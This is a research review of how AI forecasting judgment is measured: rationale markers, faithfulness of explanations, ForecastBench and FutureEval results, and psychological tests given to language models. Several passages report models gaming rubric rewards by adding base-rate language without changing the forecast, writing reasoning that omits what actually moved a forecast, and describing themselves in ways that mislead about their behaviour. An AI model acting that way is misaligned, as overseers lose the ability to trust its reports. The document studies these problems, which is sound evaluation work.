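Karvetski and colleagues tested their markers only on rationales by people, and no published study seems to have tested them on rationales by models. The weights given to the markers might not carry over. A volunteer who looks up a base rate and mentions it in a 35-word note has shown some knowledge and effort, but a language model can produce several paragraphs with base rates, counterarguments and caveats on any question with almost no effort.

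The best evidence on such patterns in models comes from *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026). The researchers trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to predict sudden rises in an index of supply disruptions, and rewarded it only for accurate probabilities. Its Brier score on 452 later questions improved from 0.143 to 0.079 (on the scale from 0 to 1). Another language model checked the reasoning for six patterns. The share of answers that referred to a base rate rose from 9% to 50%, and the share that used statistical modelling from 48% to 100%.

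Nobody had rewarded the model for these patterns, so it is encouraging that they appeared alongside better accuracy. But they may not help distinguish good forecasts from bad ones, because a pattern that appears in every answer can't correlate with accuracy.

Turtel and colleagues also acknowledge that their rubric detects whether a pattern is present, not whether the reasoning is correct. In their own example, the model was asked whether an index for waste residues, which had just risen by 0.28, would rise by more than 0.46 the next month. The trained model said it would treat the index as a random walk, but then assumed an expected rise of another 0.28, when the expected change in a random walk is zero. From that assumption it calculated a probability of about 16%, but it answered 30%. Before training, it had answered 20% with hardly any statistics. Such jumps occurred in about 10% of the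 test questions. One question can't show which version forecasts better, but the answer with the mistake would clearly score higher on the rubric.

The patterns would become even less informative if developers rewarded them directly. A model could then improve its grade by adding a sentence about base rates without changing its forecast. This is a practical concern because developers have begun to combine forecasting agents with rubric-based rewards, as in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026).

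Something similar can happen with people. Karvetski and colleagues studied 413 newcomers to the tournament, of whom 214 had been randomly assigned to training in probability and 199 had not. The trained group's rationales contained more statistical reasoning and more facts, but the two groups were almost equally accurate (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations). With a sample this small, training could still have improved accuracy by up to about 0.2 standard deviations, and the project's main trials did find an improvement. But the change in the trained group's writing was much easier to detect than any change in their accuracy.

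Asking models for better reasoning has also had little effect on accuracy. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) reports that a prompt for step-by-step reasoning from frequencies improved Brier scores by only about 0.008, when typical scores were around 0.22. A superforecaster's prompt for calculations with conditional odds appeared to make forecasts worse.

An alternative is to grade what an explanation claims about the world. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) had models forecast past events using only articles from before a set date. In one condition, the models also had to draw a graph of the events they expected to influence the outcome. The researchers compared these graphs with ones built after the outcome was known. Correct forecasts came with graphs that had anticipated more of the important events, so the content of the reasoning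 was informative about accuracy. But having to draw a graph lowered accuracy for all six models, from 68.8% to 64.4% on average. The grading also relies partly on hindsight, because a forecaster can score worse for sensibly expecting likely events that then don't happen.

To test the markers directly, researchers could collect many forecasts from one model on questions that resolve after its training, then check whether the forecasts with better-scoring rationales are more accurate. Comparing different models isn't enough, because stronger models probably write better and forecast better for separate reasons.

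### Whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its forecast

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Markers can predict accuracy even when the explanation is unfaithful, and people's rationales may also be justifications they thought of afterwards. Faithfulness matters more when someone reads a rationale to find out why a forecast went wrong, or to check that a model weighs evidence sensibly.

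Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested whether the written reasoning of a small model trained for forecasting changes when its forecast does. They gave the model news articles with each question, removed one article at a time, and measured how much the forecast and the reasoning changed. In 460 cases, removing an article moved the forecast by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally did between repeated runs of the same prompt.

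The true rate of hidden influence could be higher or lower than 23%. The researchers measured changes in reasoning by how much the wording overlapped, so they could have missed a small edit that reversed an argument. They also averaged only three answers per prompt, so some of the five-point shifts may have been random. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes this randomness as a general problem with faithfulness tests, because a model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt.

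Sarfati and colleagues also made a larger version of the model answer without writing any reasoning. Its answer matched its usual one on 67% of the main test questions, and its confidence was nearly the same with or without reasoning (a rank correlation of .90). Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes similar findings from other work, in which models keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. The length and care of the written reasoning are therefore a poor guide to how much work went into the forecast. The explanation may still be true, just as a doctor who recognises measles at a glance can give the real reasons afterwards.

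The same model was much more open about evidence that the researchers had planted. When they added one misleading article to each of 489 questions, the model followed it and cited it in 81% of cases, and followed it without mentioning it in only 2.5%. A test based on planted articles would therefore make the model look far more faithful than a test based on removing real ones. (The two percentages have different denominators, so they aren't directly comparable.)

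Other tests insert a mistake into the reasoning and check whether the answer changes, as *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) explains. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the parts of a question that most affect the answer with the parts the explanation mentions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions.

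One explanation can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a model gives a president an 80% chance of re-election and explains that incumbents usually win. If a researcher changes the explanation to say that incumbents usually lose, and the forecast falls, the explanation passes the first test. But it fails the second if removing an opinion poll from the prompt also lowers the forecast, because the explanation never mentioned the poll. Results on one subject may also not hold for another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers validate faithfulness measures using known answers that are specific to particular tasks.

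Researchers can examine the model's internal activity instead of relying on its written explanation. Sarfati and colleagues trained a simple classifier on that activity to estimate whether a forecast would prove correct. In the 107 cases where the forecast moved but the reasoning did not, the classifier's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time.

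## How accurately AI systems forecast real events

To check whether a test identifies good judgment in AI models, researchers need a separate record of how well those models judge. Forecasting tournaments provided that record for people. Two contests now score AI systems in a similar way and compare them with top human forecasters. In both, the best AI systems are about as accurate as those forecasters, on questions that are mostly due to be answered within months.

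### ForecastBench and the parity finding

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that Karger, Chen and colleagues introduced in a 2024 paper of the same name. Every two weeks it releases 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions, all yes-or-no questions about future events. Market questions, such as whether anyone will walk on Mars by 2030, come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Software generates dataset questions by filling in templates from public data, for example to ask whether the Philippines will have more riots in a given month than its recent average. The two kinds count equally towards the overall score.

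In July 2024, 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public forecast 200 of these questions. On the 0 to 1 scale, the median superforecaster forecast had a Brier score of 0.096 and the median public forecast 0.121. The best AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 when given the human crowd's forecasts on the market questions. Without those forecasts, the best model score was 0.136.

AI systems since then have answered different questions, so the Institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. For a market question, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), superforecasters scored 0.083 on the 57 market questions from their round that have closed, and the price scored 0.100, so their adjusted score is −0.017. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. Dataset questions have no price, so a statistical model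 estimates their difficulty from how well other forecasters did. Results from AI models that took part in several rounds allow the difficulty of old and new questions to be compared.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) found that superforecasters were more accurate than the best model, GPT-4.5, with adjusted scores of 0.081 and 0.101 respectively (lower is better). The paper projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028.

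In July 2026, slightly earlier than expected, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the forecasting company Cassi AI, had a p-value of .41. If it were exactly as accurate as superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between .14 and .16. Values like these are also common when one side is slightly better but there are too few data to show it, so they don't prove equality. The Institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

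Cassi's system also ranked above superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. In early results on dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

### FutureEval

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a contest called FutureEval, in which developers enter forecasting bots. A team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions in the same season, so comparing them with the bots requires no adjustment for difficulty. The spring 2026 season had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of the questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots.

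Metaculus chose the ten best bots using only questions that the professionals had not answered, then compared the two teams on the 99 shared ones. If it had used the shared questions for both steps, the bot team would have included bots that were merely lucky on them. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(b / p),

where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened. If the professionals said 80% and the bots 65%, the bots score about −21.

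| Season | Bot team's average score | Clear win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer figure, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), is equivalent to 79.8% against 80%. The p-value of .935 implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could really be ahead by as much as 80% to 75%. The change since the second quarter of 2025 is much larger than that margin, but the change since spring is small enough that it could easily be chance.

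People still do better in the individual rankings. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring. The rankings use total points, which favours forecasters who answer every question. In spring, one bot had the fifth-best average among all bots and professionals but placed fifteenth because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions.

The same bias can favour bots in contests open to the public. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a simple bot using Claude 4.5 Sonnet that ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring Metaculus Cup, but only 33rd against the 54 people who had forecast more than three-quarters of the questions. More elaborate bots have done better. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup in August. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting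 company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

### Are the 2024 superforecasters a fair comparison?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the parity finding. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with human forecasts from July 2024, and that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts.

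The age of the forecasts matters because the adjustment assumes that a given lead over the market was as hard to achieve in 2024 as in 2026. If prediction markets have become more accurate since then, the newer AI systems face a harder task and parity understates their skill; if markets have become less accurate, parity overstates it. Dominus checked whether the mix of easy and hard market questions in 2024 had favoured the superforecasters, and found almost no effect. A more serious limitation is that the superforecasters' market score depends on only 57 questions, so their true lead over the market price could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.035.

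FutureEval is the best answer to this objection, since its professionals are forecasting now and its result is much the same. The 2026 results no longer support Good Judgment's claim that people are still ahead, though the large leads of Metaculus' professionals, which it cited, were fair evidence for 2025.

Karger and colleagues gave the superforecasters nine days, and about halfway through let them see one another's forecasts and discuss each question. Still, each question got only eight forecasts on average, and nine days leave little time for news to arrive. In the Good Judgment Project, where questions stayed open for months, updating forecasts was strongly linked to accuracy. ForecastBench scores a single forecast for each question and deadline, so it doesn't measure this skill in either people or AI systems.

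The Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. Good Judgment would prefer an ongoing contest with updates, on questions chosen by real decision makers.

### Copying the market price

Good Judgment's other main objection is that AI systems may be copying prediction markets. ForecastBench's tournament includes each market's price in the prompt, taken ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with those prices, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Markets are accurate, so copying their prices scores well, but it requires no judgment about the event.

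ForecastBench now reports scores on an index where 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI. Dominus calculated that the benchmark's own test models typically score 51.5% on market questions when they aren't given the market price and 68.1% when they are. They would have scored 70.9% by submitting the price unchanged.

A stricter test of judgment is therefore whether a forecaster can beat the market price. Of 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. This comparison puts the entries at a slight disadvantage, because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the older price given in the prompt. Even so, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than a forecaster that copied the older price.

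Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to passing. They beat the price by 0.022 and 0.017, with p-values of .004 and .017 before the correction. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom ForecastBench chose as its benchmark in 2024, but less convincing for Cassi, which drew attention by topping the same leaderboard. Any luck that put Cassi there would also lower its p-value.

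The superforecasters also had the market price, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. Copying the market therefore can't explain why the top AI systems matched the superforecasters, since both started from the same price and both seem to have improved on it.

Most AI models probably add much less information to the market price than superforecasters do. In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, Vaticinus Research (2026) predicted outcomes from the price alone, then measured how much adding a model's forecast improved the prediction. Over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, the improvement was about 0.001 on a logarithmic scale, and it did not grow between 2024 and 2026. For superforecasters it was about 0.09, which is like giving the actual outcome a 55% chance instead of 50%. The superforecaster figure is rough because it comes from one round with 56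 questions. Vaticinus, which develops forecasting systems itself, also found tentative signs that outside entries with research tools add more than the standard models.

The *Financial Times* compared an AI system with the market on US interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the system only matched the market, and its explanations cited market prices. Before a rate cut in September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. This one decision is weak evidence for Good Judgment's claim of superior judgment. Even if the true chance had been 95%, a forecast of 100% would have looked better than the market's 19 times out of 20.

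Profits in prediction markets would also be evidence that an AI forecasts better than the market price. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Founders whose systems lost money have less reason to mention it, so we can't tell from a few such stories how often AI beats the market.

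### Assembled systems and single models

Most of the top entries are systems with several components rather than single models. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters it and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability. The bot that won FutureEval in spring runs several search services at once and combines repeated forecasts.

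Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good scaffolding, meaning the software around a model, is worth about nine months of model progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised systems. Metaculus also enters its own simple bots, which use different models but the same prompt. In spring, for the first time in the series, none of them reached the top ten.

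A psychological test given to GPT-5.1 should therefore be checked against GPT-5.1's own forecasts, not those of a system that combines several models. Metaculus' simple bots are well suited to this because they all answer mostly the same questions with the same prompt. Their ranking is still imprecise after about 300 questions. The top bot, which used GPT-5.1, averaged 11.3 points (error range 7.2 to 15.5), while the twelfth averaged 5.9 (1.8 to 10.0). A correlation between test results and forecasting skill will be hard to detect among models this close.

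ForecastBench's rankings look more reliable. Vaticinus found that Brier rankings from random halves of the market questions had a reliability of .87, about the same as for people in the Good Judgment Project. But only some of the entries had the market price in their prompts, which would produce large and consistent differences in accuracy even among models with identical judgment.

Research also affects the scores. Winning bots in FutureEval used about 1.7 distinct research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the others. De Neufville argues that AI systems do well mainly because they can research so much so quickly, and that people often rely on judgment when they don't have time for analysis. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A forecaster who finds those results needs less judgment about Ethiopian politics. One way to separate research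 skill from judgment is to give every AI agent the same fixed set of evidence.

### Leaked answers and lucky bets

Live contests are slow, so developers often use pastcasting, in which a model forecasts past events using only information from before they happened. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways the answers can leak to the model.

A model can sometimes work out the answer to a test question just from knowing that the question has already been resolved. For example, a tester in 2025 might use an old question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have been resolved by 2025 if the answer was "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and 10% in another, had this kind of flaw.

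Search engines leak information too, because they often misdate pages and use newer information to rank old ones. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A model's training data may also include events after its official cutoff. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023, but when the researchers told it that its cutoff was later, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. The answer may have been a guess, since earlier reports had mentioned a possible meeting.

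ForecastBench and FutureEval avoid these leaks by using questions about the future, but they can still reward gambling. Suppose a contest has 100 questions that all depend on an evenly matched election. Each question has an 80% chance of resolving "yes" if the left wins and a 20% chance if the right wins. An honest forecaster says 50% on every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who assumes the left will win says 80% on every question and can expect a score of 0.16 if the left wins and 0.52 if it loses. The gambler does worse on average (0.34) but has an even chance of beating the honest forecaster. With hundreds of entrants, a few gamblers are likely to finish near the top.

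Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, because a forecaster who wins by gambling is unlikely to keep winning. Cassi has also done well in other contests, so its ForecastBench result is less likely to be luck. Its bot came sixth of 173 in FutureEval's spring tournament and was fourth in the summer Metaculus Cup in late August.

Scores can also mislead because some papers report the percentage of forecasts on the correct side of 50%, which gives forecasts of 51% and 99% the same credit. An accurate forecaster also loses points if a market or an automated checker records the wrong outcome. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for one automated method.

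### Which questions remain little tested

Parity with top forecasters is good evidence that an AI system can put accurate probabilities on well-defined questions about the near future, which is one part of good judgment. Even within ForecastBench, many questions leave little room for judgment. About half of the market questions are priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders consider them nearly settled. Good Judgment also points out that some market questions resemble dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

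Question format may also matter. In FutureEval's spring season, the bot team did better than the professionals on questions about quantities (3.5 points) but worse on multiple-choice questions (−5.0 points). There were only 21 quantity questions and 9 multiple-choice questions, so the difference could be due to chance. ForecastBench plans to add quantile questions.

Long-range forecasts are mostly untested because the answers aren't known yet. ForecastBench includes some questions that look up to ten years ahead, but the three-year forecasts from its 2024 round can't be scored until July 2027, and the ten-year forecasts can't be scored until 2034. The original comparison with superforecasters covered dataset questions up to 180 days ahead. An AI system could forecast excellently over that period and still be poor at judging where a slow trend will lead.

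Conditional questions ask how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. Alexander reported in November 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on these about a year earlier, and that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and a new benchmark is under way.

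Models showed a related weakness in ForecastBench's first round, when they had to estimate the chances of combinations of two events. The best model scored 0.130, worse than the 0.076 obtained by multiplying superforecasters' separate probabilities as if the two events were unrelated. Those models are now old, but the result shows why accuracy on single events doesn't guarantee an understanding of how events are connected.

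Even an accurate conditional forecast may not help someone decide what to do. A recession could help the Democrats win and also make a crash more likely, so crashes could be more common after Democratic victories even if the victories did not cause them. Researchers can't rerun an election, so the Institute is testing causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. Nobody yet knows how well skill in the game carries over to the real world.

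Alexander writes that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. His example is that in summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. A single forecast is weak evidence, and Alexander notes that some experts see no special problem with forecasting AI.

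## Giving human psychological tests to language models

Forecasting contests take months to show how accurate a model is, so a short test that predicted the result would be useful. Such tests exist for people, and in a general sample, scores on a battery of reasoning tasks correlated at about −.67 with forecast error. A language model can answer the same items in minutes, but all the evidence linking the scores to judgment comes from people. Questionnaires and puzzles also have different problems when a model takes them.

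### Questionnaires on open-mindedness and thinking style

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave 20 models from 2022 to 2024 many of the tests that psychologists have given to forecasters, including a scale of actively open-minded thinking, the Cognitive Reflection Test and base-rate problems. Example prompts told the models to act like survey participants. On the questionnaires and reflection items combined, the more advanced models appeared to favour rational thinking more than people do.

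Other answers in the same study make this hard to take at face value. One questionnaire measures preferences for rational and intuitive thinking separately, and nearly all the models scored above people on the intuitive scale too. On another questionnaire, every model rated itself a more rational decision-maker than people rate themselves, but most also described themselves as avoidant, dependent and spontaneous. A respondent who agrees with most statements would produce this pattern.

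Reversed items should cancel out a habit of agreeing, but they can also make meaningless answers look human. Suppose a scale from 1 to 5 has five ordinary items and five reversed ones, and a model answers 4 to all of them. The reversed answers count as 2, so the average is 3. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* reports that human averages on one personality test range from 2.89 to 3.66. The model's score would therefore look like an ordinary person's, even though its answers didn't depend on what the items said.

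Models also differ in how readily they claim to have feelings, and this affects questionnaires on many subjects. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) reported the results of giving 45 questionnaires to 50 models. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models. Items about inner experience tended to fall towards one end of this dimension and socially desirable items towards the other, though such features explained only 22% of the variation among items. The need-for-closure scale, which the Good Judgment Project gave its forecasters, had an absolute correlation of .913 with the dimension, about the same as a questionnaire designed to detect people who present themselves too favourably (.910).

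Two models with different need-for-closure scores may therefore differ mainly in how they talk about themselves. But the overlap might be smaller with ordinary scoring, because Plisiecki and colleagues kept only the strongest pattern in the models' answers to each questionnaire, which makes a shared dimension easier to find.

### When the same score means different things

Measurement invariance, the condition that a score means the same thing in two groups, has a formal definition. The usual model of a questionnaire answer is

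X = α + λξ + ε.

Here ξ is the trait, such as open-mindedness, and λ (the factor loading) is how strongly the answer depends on it. The baseline α is the expected answer when ξ is zero, and ε is noise. Invariance requires that a person and a model with the same ξ are equally likely to give each answer. If models agree with everything, α is higher for them, and they score higher at the same level of the trait. If λ is near zero for models, their answers contain almost no information about the trait.

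Researchers can check whether test items group together in models' answers as they do in people's. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that the human groupings fit models' answers poorly for both personality and values.

The result depends on the questionnaire, though. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) examined 37 models as stand-ins for survey respondents. On a questionnaire about work performance, all 30 models that gave a usable solution reproduced the human structure better than chance. On one about attitudes to change, only 16 of 37 did. Among models, scales that should measure different things also overlapped too much in 67% of cases on average, compared with 4 of 12 cases (33%) among people. Testers therefore can't know whether the open-mindedness scale works for models without checking it.

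### Self-descriptions and behaviour

Human questionnaires might fail on models only because they ask about things models don't do, such as enjoying parties or tidying a bedroom. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five highly reliable traits (alphas of at least .93). Then 151 people rated the models' replies to everyday requests on the same traits.

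The models' self-descriptions correlated only .09 on average with the human ratings. The ratings were noisy but reliable enough to allow correlations of .55 to .78. People agreed most about how guarded the models were, yet self-described guardedness correlated −.14 with their ratings. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it as much more guarded. The correlation was highest for wordiness (.40), but self-described wordiness hardly predicted how many words the models wrote (.12).

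How a question was asked also mattered a great deal. When Contreras measured the same tendencies with statements and with short scenarios, the models' rankings in one format were unrelated to their rankings in the other (average correlation −.07). Contreras also cites a 2024 study by Akshat Gupta and colleagues in which models' answers to personality tests changed with the order of the response options.

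Two other studies support the finding that models' self-descriptions predict their behaviour poorly. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' personality scores were stable but did not consistently predict their behaviour in tasks. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) tested 25 models in scenarios written to match questionnaire statements, and the models' self-descriptions still often failed to predict how they ranked in those scenarios.

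Better results come from asking about a specific behaviour. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards a particular task, then gave them the task. Across three of the four tasks, the answers correlated .40 with behaviour, about as well as intentions predict behaviour in people. A test of the Big Five, five broad personality traits such as extraversion, predicted nothing. But the researchers had put the questions and the task in the same conversation, where a model can read its earlier answers and act accordingly. Separate conversations gave a different picture:

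| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 |
| Going along with others' wrong answers | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | .22 | .12 |

The honesty result is the most relevant to forecasting, because that task tested whether the models' confidence was calibrated, and it is the best evidence that a questionnaire can measure something about a model's judgment. But when the results from all the tasks were pooled, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. Each correlation also compares a model only with itself under different settings, such as random seeds and system prompts, so it doesn't show that a model with a better attitude to calibration is better calibrated than other models, which is what someone choosing between models wants to know.

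In the fourth task, on implicit bias, the correlation was negative (−.59). Models that said more strongly that they intended to avoid stereotypes gave more stereotyped answers, and separating the conversations did not change this. A model's self-description can therefore be consistently related to its behaviour and still mislead anyone who takes it literally.

### What "AI Psychometrics" validated

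*AI Psychometrics* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much more favourable conclusion. It reports several kinds of validity for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Llama models, though the older Llama fell short on one of them. The questionnaire had 13 statements about shopping on Amazon, covering how useful and easy to use its product recommendations are and whether the respondent will keep buying there. The researchers also surveyed 248 human shoppers.

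The models' answers varied too little for statistical analysis, even at different settings. The researchers therefore began each of 500 runs per model with a random answer to a random question. The model then answered the other questions one at a time with its earlier answers in view. If the random answer was that recommendations make shopping very enjoyable, the model would tend to answer similar statements favourably. GPT-4o's answers were highly consistent within each run (alphas of .91 to .96), which shows that it recognises which statements go together. This consistency doesn't show that GPT-4o has a stable attitude to shopping, because the random first answer influenced the later ones.

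The researchers also use "predictive validity" in an unusual sense, to mean how well some questionnaire answers predict others. Answers about usefulness and ease of use explained 44% of the variance in GPT-4o's answers about future purchases, compared with 60% for people. The researchers measured no outcome outside the questionnaire.

Ease of use and usefulness were both positively related to purchase intentions in models and people, which was the study's test of external validity. But ease of use mattered much more than usefulness for people (weights of .65 and .22), while usefulness mattered more for GPT-4o (.46, against .30 for ease of use). Even a perfect match would only have shown that GPT-4o can imitate shoppers. That could be valuable in market research, but accurately imitating average human answers is no evidence that the model's own forecasts are accurate.

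### Cognitive reflection and memorised puzzles

Reflection tests have right answers, so scoring them doesn't depend on how a model describes itself, but models may have seen the answers. In one item, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days. The cave is half full on day 59, but many people answer day 30. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) found that early models gave the tempting wrong answer to such items less than 5% of the time, because they mostly failed to understand the question. The largest GPT-3 models gave it 70% to 90% of the time, compared with 55% for people, and the first ChatGPT models did much better. Zhou and colleagues found that advanced models outperformed people on the reflection test, but acknowledge that the models may have seen such tests in training.

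*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested memorisation directly by giving nine models the first 40% of well-known riddles. The models completed up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. Models that recalled more riddles also answered them more accurately (a rank correlation of .88). Recall might not fully explain this, since a larger model may both remember more and reason better. But all nine models did worse on questions that resembled riddles but had literal answers, which suggests they were partly relying on familiar patterns.

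A good way to separate memory from reasoning is to change a famous problem so that the remembered answer is wrong. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) does this with the Monty Hall problem. In the original, there is a car behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining door wins the car two times in three.

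In the new version, there is one car and two sheep, and the contestant wants a particular valuable sheep. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens another door at random from those hiding a sheep and reveals the ordinary one. There are two ways this can happen:

- The contestant first picked the valuable sheep (probability 1/3). The host must then reveal the ordinary one, so the combined probability is 1/3.
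- The contestant first picked the car (probability 1/3). The host reveals the ordinary sheep half the time, so the combined probability is 1/6.

The first case is twice as likely, so the contestant should stay. Several models answered "switch". For a model, the tempting wrong answer may be the one it has memorized, so a problem like this could test reflection even when the bat-and-ball question no longer does. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) requires a new reflection item to have an obvious but wrong answer, a single right answer, and no close resemblance to published items. Anyone writing a test for models would also have to check that the wrong answer is tempting for models as well as people.

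Test items that models have memorised may still rank them roughly correctly. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) altered the conditions of elementary school problems, and the scores of 23 models typically fell by more than half. Memorisation had inflated the original scores, but they correlated .72 with scores on the altered problems, so they were still useful for comparing models. The models tested are now old, and both figures may be different for current ones.

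### Numeracy and base rates

Ordinary probability questions are too easy for current models. Avena and colleagues tested eight models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, on 50 textbook exercises. Average accuracy was 96%, and nine of the 16 configurations scored above 99%. The Good Judgment Project's numeracy questions were also too easy for people.

Classic base-rate problems are probably no better. In one that Zhou and colleagues used, a study has 995 nurses and 5 doctors, and John, a randomly chosen participant, lives in a fancy neighbourhood and cares about his career. He is probably a nurse, unless that description is more than 199 times as likely to fit a doctor as a nurse. Anyone who has seen a similar problem can recognise the trick from the lopsided numbers, and most of the newer models that Zhou and colleagues tested resisted most such biases.

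Harder problems separate models better. On 20 counterintuitive problems, the 16 model configurations averaged 59%, and the best, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, scored 84%. Newer models will probably score higher, so a useful test needs a steady supply of new problems. Disguising well-known puzzles lowered scores by more than 20% on average.

Avena and colleagues also added a wrong suggestion to each problem. Scores fell by 11% when the suggestion was only a wrong answer, by 7% when it was a wrong answer with a fallacious argument written by the researchers, and by 34% when it was wrong reasoning that another model had produced. Some of the models with the highest original scores, including DeepSeek V3.2, were among the most easily misled. This could matter for forecasting, where a model reads many articles containing confident opinions. A numeracy score from textbook problems without misleading suggestions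 gives little indication of how well the model will handle those articles.

More capable models may not be less biased. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) found that model size explained at most about 20% of the variation in models' resistance to any one bias. For representativeness, the tendency to judge by resemblance to a stereotype, it explained less than 1%. Bias tests might therefore measure something that general ability tests miss. But scores on a noisy test would also be almost unrelated to model size, so researchers need to check the tests' reliability before interpreting this result.

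### Matrix reasoning

Among the tests in the Good Judgment Project, matrix puzzles were the best single predictor of forecasting accuracy. Researchers can generate new ones automatically, which reduces the risk that models have memorised the answers. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) gave ten models 140 picture puzzles and 200 text versions that used strings of symbols instead of shapes. The models did better on the text versions. People scored 81% on the pictures and about 44% on the text, though only nine people tried the text version.

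The researchers argue that both versions measure fluid intelligence because that ability doesn't depend on the format. People and models had opposite results, which is a reason to doubt this claim. Some models failed the picture version because they misread the pictures, so a low score on it can reflect poor vision more than poor reasoning. Forecasting questions are mostly text, so the text version is the more natural one to compare with forecasts.

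Even on text, the ranking depended on how the models had to answer:

| Model | Choosing from eight options | Writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 69% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 60.5% |

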